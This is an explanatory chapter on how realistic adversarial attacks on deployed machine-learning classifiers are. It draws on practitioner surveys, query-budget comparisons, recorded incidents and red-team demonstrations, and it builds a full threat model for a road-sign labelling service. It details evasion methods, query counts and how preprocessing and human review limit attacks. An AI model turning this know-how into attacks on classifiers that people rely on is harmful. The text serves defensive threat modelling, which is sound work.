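The third row may have the wrong label. The rows that include submitting inputs add up to 46.4 percent, but Grosse and colleagues report elsewhere that only 39.5 percent of participants let outsiders query the model, while 49.1 percent let them see its outputs. The figures would agree if the 7.4 percent in the third row were systems whose outputs outsiders can see but whose inputs they can't choose.

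Only 4.1 percent of the systems met the assumptions of white-box evasion, while 34.6 percent met those of black-box evasion. The share of systems open to a paying customer could be higher, because these figures count only access open to anyone and the questionnaire grouped clients with employees.

Most participants (71.6 percent) said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6 percent said it was public. But at least 42 percent of those with inaccessible data had taken some of it from public sources, and 10 percent had taken more than three quarters of it from there. An attacker could therefore obtain part of a training set without access to the company's files. Of all participants, 48.1 percent also fine-tuned models made by others, so an attacker might be able to download the model that the target started from.

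Grosse and colleagues put the survey's margin of error at about 6 percentage points. That figure would apply to a random sample, but the participants were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America. They could also report only the access they knew about. The survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its results may not hold for products built on a hosted chatbot.

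### Permitted queries and the queries attacks need

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the lowest number that attacks needed in each of 11 black-box evasion papers. They took the attack figures from the survey by Mahmood and colleagues.

| Queries allowed or needed | Share of participants' systems | Evasion papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
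| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

The attacks in most of the papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few systems set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues describe access as either very limited or unlimited. Among the systems that allow any queries, about 35 percent allow fewer than 100, another 35 percent have no limit, and 30 percent fall in between. A company can easily add a limit, so Grosse and colleagues advise researchers not to rely on unlimited access.

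The eight papers remain relevant despite the mismatch, since an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8 and 44.4 percent of the systems. The lower figure covers systems that allow at least 100 queries, and the higher one also includes those that allow fewer. By the same reasoning, a label-only attack that needs 5,000 queries, as HopSkipJump did for a chosen label on CIFAR-10, could target at most about 24 percent.

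Attacks have improved since the papers in the table. RIBA needed a median of 50 queries on CIFAR-10, so it would have fooled that network on more than half of the images within a limit of 99 queries. But RIBA needs scores, and the survey doesn't show how many systems return them. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask about this but dropped the question when pretests showed that it was too specific for participants whose systems don't output classes.

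More than half of the participants worked with at most 1,000 input features, whereas a traffic-sign image has 3,072. Having fewer features can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. For example, estimating every slope by symmetric differences takes 200 queries for 100 features. However, an attacker may be unable to change many of the features in a loan application or a network log. An attacker might also need expert knowledge, since 37.8 percent of participants relied on a domain expert.

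The survey also suggests that delays would matter in practice. Only 11 percent of participants said their application was not time-critical at all, and 35.8 percent needed results in real time. About a third used energy-saving methods, which some slowdown attacks exploit.

Practitioners may still worry less about availability than about confidentiality and integrity. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, who considered confidentiality and integrity crucial for the data going into a model, and availability less so. Denial of service was among the threats that concerned them least. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the most likely attack on such a network, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. The sample is tiny, and the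 researchers recruited part of it at a 2023 conference. They didn't ask about the access that systems give, so their results can't update the 2023 percentages.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes attackers with even less access to network intrusion detectors. It argues that these detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries, and it considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

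### Cheaper ways to get a wrong answer

Even an attacker with enough access may have an easier option. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This takes no expertise and always stops the network from seeing the sign, whatever the light or viewing angle. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows signs down.

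Gilmer and colleagues divide attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguised face, shown to a camera while guards watch |
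| Any input that contains the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
| Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most papers on defences assumed something close to the first row, where the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would face this restriction and found none. Someone streaming a pirated match, for instance, can add a visible border because viewers don't mind it.

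They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the network misclassifies one. If the sign recogniser is 98 percent accurate, a customer who uploads 1,000 ordinary photographs can expect about 20 wrong labels. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs makes this attack easier. But the customer can't choose which sign the network misreads or what label it gets, so the method suits only an attacker who will accept any error.

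Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no cases caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then examined about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a company's deep-learning phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, they found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

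Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. One image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, the winners' 288 fewer queries would have saved about 70 cents, far less than the cost of an extra hour of a skilled person's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

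This evidence is weaker for attacks that succeed. A phishing page that the detector confidently accepted would not be among the 9,000 uncertain ones, and an incident database includes only attacks that someone noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for better forensic methods.

An absence of gradients isn't evidence that attackers don't use optimisation. The Square Attack optimises without estimating a gradient, and an attacker can run it without understanding how it works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that attackers may avoid gradients, but suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best.

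### When rare attacks still matter

A company doesn't need to expect many attacks for a defence to be worthwhile. In a result that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network made fewer errors than an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1 percent of the inputs. That calculation counts every error equally. If an error caused by an attacker costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the defence pays when

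p · c · (reduction in errors under attack) > (1 − p) · (increase in ordinary errors),

where p is the share of inputs that come from attackers. Suppose a defence lowers the sign recogniser's error rate under attack from 100 to 40 percent but raises its ordinary error rate from 2 to 5 percent. With c = 1, the defence is worthwhile if p is above 4.8 percent. With c = 100, it is worthwhile if p is above 0.05 percent, or one input in 2,000.

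Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others about the test set attack. He argues that the number of possible errors usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. For example, a network with a 2 percent error rate may be safer than one with 1 percent if anyone can reliably trigger the 1 percent network's errors.

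Attackers can also spread the effort of building a tool over many attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a security practitioner who says that most of the effort goes into the engineering needed to produce varied attacks, and that the optimisation itself takes little. If a tool takes 100 hours to build, that is 100 hours per file for one altered file, but about six minutes per file for 1,000. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that optimisers let attackers produce adversarial examples automatically and at scale. Grosse and colleagues conclude that companies need defences even if only a few of them match the exact assumptions of attack papers.

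### Recorded incidents and demonstrations

The non-profit organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2024) describes its new case studies as based on real attacks or on realistic exercises by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. The examples below show why these two kinds of evidence should be kept separate.

| Target | Attacker | Status | Method |
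|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for a tax system in China | Two fraudsters | Real incident | Generated video, fed in through a virtual camera |
| Commercial phishing detector | Unknown | Real incident | Phishing pages resembling legitimate sites |
| Commercial face identification service | MITRE's red team | Demonstration | Physical changes, aimed at a chosen wrong identity |
| New Microsoft product for running AI on local devices | Microsoft's Azure red team | Demonstration | Automated, repeated changes to an image |
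| Microsoft Azure service | Red team | Demonstration | White-box optimisation, then submission to the live service |

The first case caused the largest known loss of the five. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the two fraudsters began in 2018, created a shell company and collected $77 million by sending false invoices through the tax system. They impersonated someone else by using a virtual camera app to show the face recognition service a generated video, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records. MITRE (2023) calls this an adversarial attack. It was an integrity violation, but the published descriptions don't mention a search for a small perturbation.

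PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reports that the detector's logs contained adversarial examples. Attackers may not have optimised them, since Apruzzese and colleagues also use "adversarial webpages" for pages that rely on old tricks.

The demonstrations are closer to the methods in research papers. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion*, the red team set out to use an automated system that kept altering an image until the model misclassified it. In PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's team combined adversarial methods with ordinary hacking techniques, such as finding valid accounts. PromptRiskDB records that the team in the Azure service exercise had the model and data offline, so that exercise was not a black-box attack. The attacks on Google Cloud Vision and on hosted digit classifiers,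 described earlier, were also demonstrations by researchers.

Demonstrating that an attack works does not show that anyone would want to use it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews the ATLAS cases and other well-known attacks described as practical. It finds that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals and that academics carried out others on production systems without malice. In May 2026, Cunningham (2026) announced a filter in ATLAS for the maturity of each technique, which may make these distinctions easier to see.

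### What surrounds the model

The network is only one part of what an attacker has to get past between the input and the final decision. The input usually goes through preprocessing first. Suppose a service shrinks each photograph by averaging blocks of four pixels. If the attacker raises all four values in a block by 8/255, the average also rises by 8/255. If the four changes have random signs, they partly cancel, and the average typically changes by only 4/255. An attacker who can query the service sees the effect of this step in its answers, while one working on a surrogate model has to guess how the service preprocesses its inputs.

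Physical sensors also limit attackers, as when an attack relies on stickers on a road sign, but only if the input really comes from the sensor. The tax fraudsters replaced the camera's feed with their own video.

A system may also use several models. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers, each with a mix of machine learning and other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that make many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not know which part of the system blocked a message, or even that a model was involved. If four layers each independently let through half of all attacks, only about 6 percent get past them all. But if each layer also wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate messages, users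 lose about 4 percent of them. An attacker who can cause more false alarms in any one layer could therefore harm availability without fooling the others.

Human review can make a successful adversarial example useless. Someone might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the photograph could then go to a human reviewer. A spray or simulated mud that also hides the number from people would work better. Reviewers may also catch a label-only attack, because its queries lie close to the decision boundary, where a classifier tends to be uncertain. The phishing detector's company sent such uncertain cases to experts.

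Reviewers can become a bottleneck, like the analysts in the intrusion-detection example. The 9,000 uncertain pages in July come to about 290 a day, slightly more than those three analysts could check.

Finally, some inputs must still work after the attacker changes them. A malware author, for example, has to turn any change in the detector's features into a real file that still runs. Suppose an intrusion detector records that a connection sent 10 packets, averaging 500 bytes and totaling 5,000 bytes. Lowering only the total to 3,000 might fool the detector, but no real connection has those three values. The attacker has to send fewer or smaller packets, which changes another feature and may break the attack. Attacks that ignore such links between features can therefore succeed in an experiment but be impossible to carry out.

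### A complete threat model for the sign service

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that threat models describe the whole system and the attacker's costs, including human labour. Gilmer and colleagues say any set of rules should have at least one realistic motive. The threat model below for the sign service follows both recommendations. The motive, the number of other customers' requests and the costs are assumptions for the example.

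| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Motive | The labels go into a road map, and the attacker wants it to show a speed limit in place of a stop sign |
| Assets | Correct labels for uploaded photographs, and timely answers for other customers |
| Integrity goal | C(x + δ) = "speed limit", where x is a photograph of a stop sign that the service labels correctly |
| Availability goal | Reduce other customers' correct answers within half a second from 9,500 a day to below 9,000, out of 10,000 requests |
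| Knowledge | The task, the 43 labels and the design of any defence, but not the architecture, weights or secret random values |
| Data held | 800 labelled training images, which the attacker can read but not change at the source, and any public pretrained model |
| Response type | The five most likely labels, with scores |
| Query budget | 1,000 a day for 30 days from one account, including queries used to train a surrogate |
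| Perturbation budget | 8/255 per pixel value in the L∞ norm, saved as an 8-bit image file (integrity goal only) |
| Cost | At most 40 hours of work at $50 an hour, plus $2.40 per 1,000 queries |
| Success measure, integrity | Share of 100 stop-sign photographs relabelled "speed limit", each with a fresh budget, and the median number of queries |
| Success measure, availability | Other customers' correct and timely answers on attack days and ordinary days, with wrong and late answers counted separately |
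| Exclusions | Changing the company's training data, breaking into its computers, using extra accounts, flooding its network, altering real signs, and retraining on uploads |

The full cost is $2,072, of which only $72 pays for queries. An attack that halves the number of queries but takes an extra hour to set up would therefore cost more overall.

The perturbation budget makes sense if staff glance at each photograph for signs of tampering but don't compare it with its label. They would probably overlook some larger changes too, so the 8/255 limit is stricter than the situation requires. An attack that succeeds within this budget would also succeed under a looser one, but a failed attack wouldn't show that the map is safe.

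Under these rules, the integrity goal looks achievable on an undefended network. "Speed limit" is among the five labels returned for the example stop sign, so the attacker can track its score. In CIFAR-10 tests where the attacker saw all scores and had a larger perturbation budget of 0.05, NES needed about 1,100 queries on average to get a chosen label, or 340 when it started from a transferred example. The budget of 30,000 queries leaves room for a harder target.

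The availability goal appears unachievable. Suppose one server takes 10 ms per image and the attacker sends all 1,000 queries at once. The queries would occupy the server for 10 seconds. If 10,000 legitimate requests are spread evenly over the day, only about one arrives in that time, but the attacker needs to disrupt more than 500. To delay that many, each query would have to occupy the server for more than four seconds, which nobody has shown for an ordinary image classifier.

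### Changing one line

Each row below changes one item in the threat model and leaves the others as they were.

| Item changed | New value | Effect on the available attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Response type | Top label only | The Square Attack and RIBA lose the scores they need. HopSkipJump fits the query budget, but its small probes may not survive 8-bit rounding. |
| Query budget | 1,000 in total | Score-based attacks remain possible, though many may run out of queries. Starting from a transferred example helps. |
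| Query budget | None before the final upload | Only transfer remains, using a pretrained model or a surrogate trained on the 800 images. |
| Data held | No images | Score-based query attacks still work. The attacker can no longer train a surrogate on the company's own images. |
| Exclusions | Attacker may change training data | Poisoning becomes possible, and the resulting errors can affect other customers. |
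| Perturbation budget | Any image | The attacker uploads a photograph of a speed-limit sign. |
| Exclusions | Attacker may use ten accounts | The attacker can send 10,000 queries a day, and a detector that treats each account separately has less to compare. |
| Exclusions | Attacker may alter real signs, but not image files | Stickers replace pixel-level changes. Knocking the sign over hides it but doesn't produce the label "speed limit". |

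A company that tested label-only output and a query limit separately would underestimate how much the two hinder an attacker together. With only labels but 30,000 queries, HopSkipJump could probably reach the chosen label if the service accepted finer pixel values. With scores but only 1,000 queries, a score-based attack still has a fair chance. But with only labels and 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median change for a chosen label on CIFAR-10 was 0.134, more than four times the perturbation budget.

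The company could also have staff compare every "speed limit" label the network outputs with its photograph before the label goes into the map. They would see a stop sign in the attacker's photograph and correct the label. The attacker would then have met the condition C(x + δ) = "speed limit" without changing the map.
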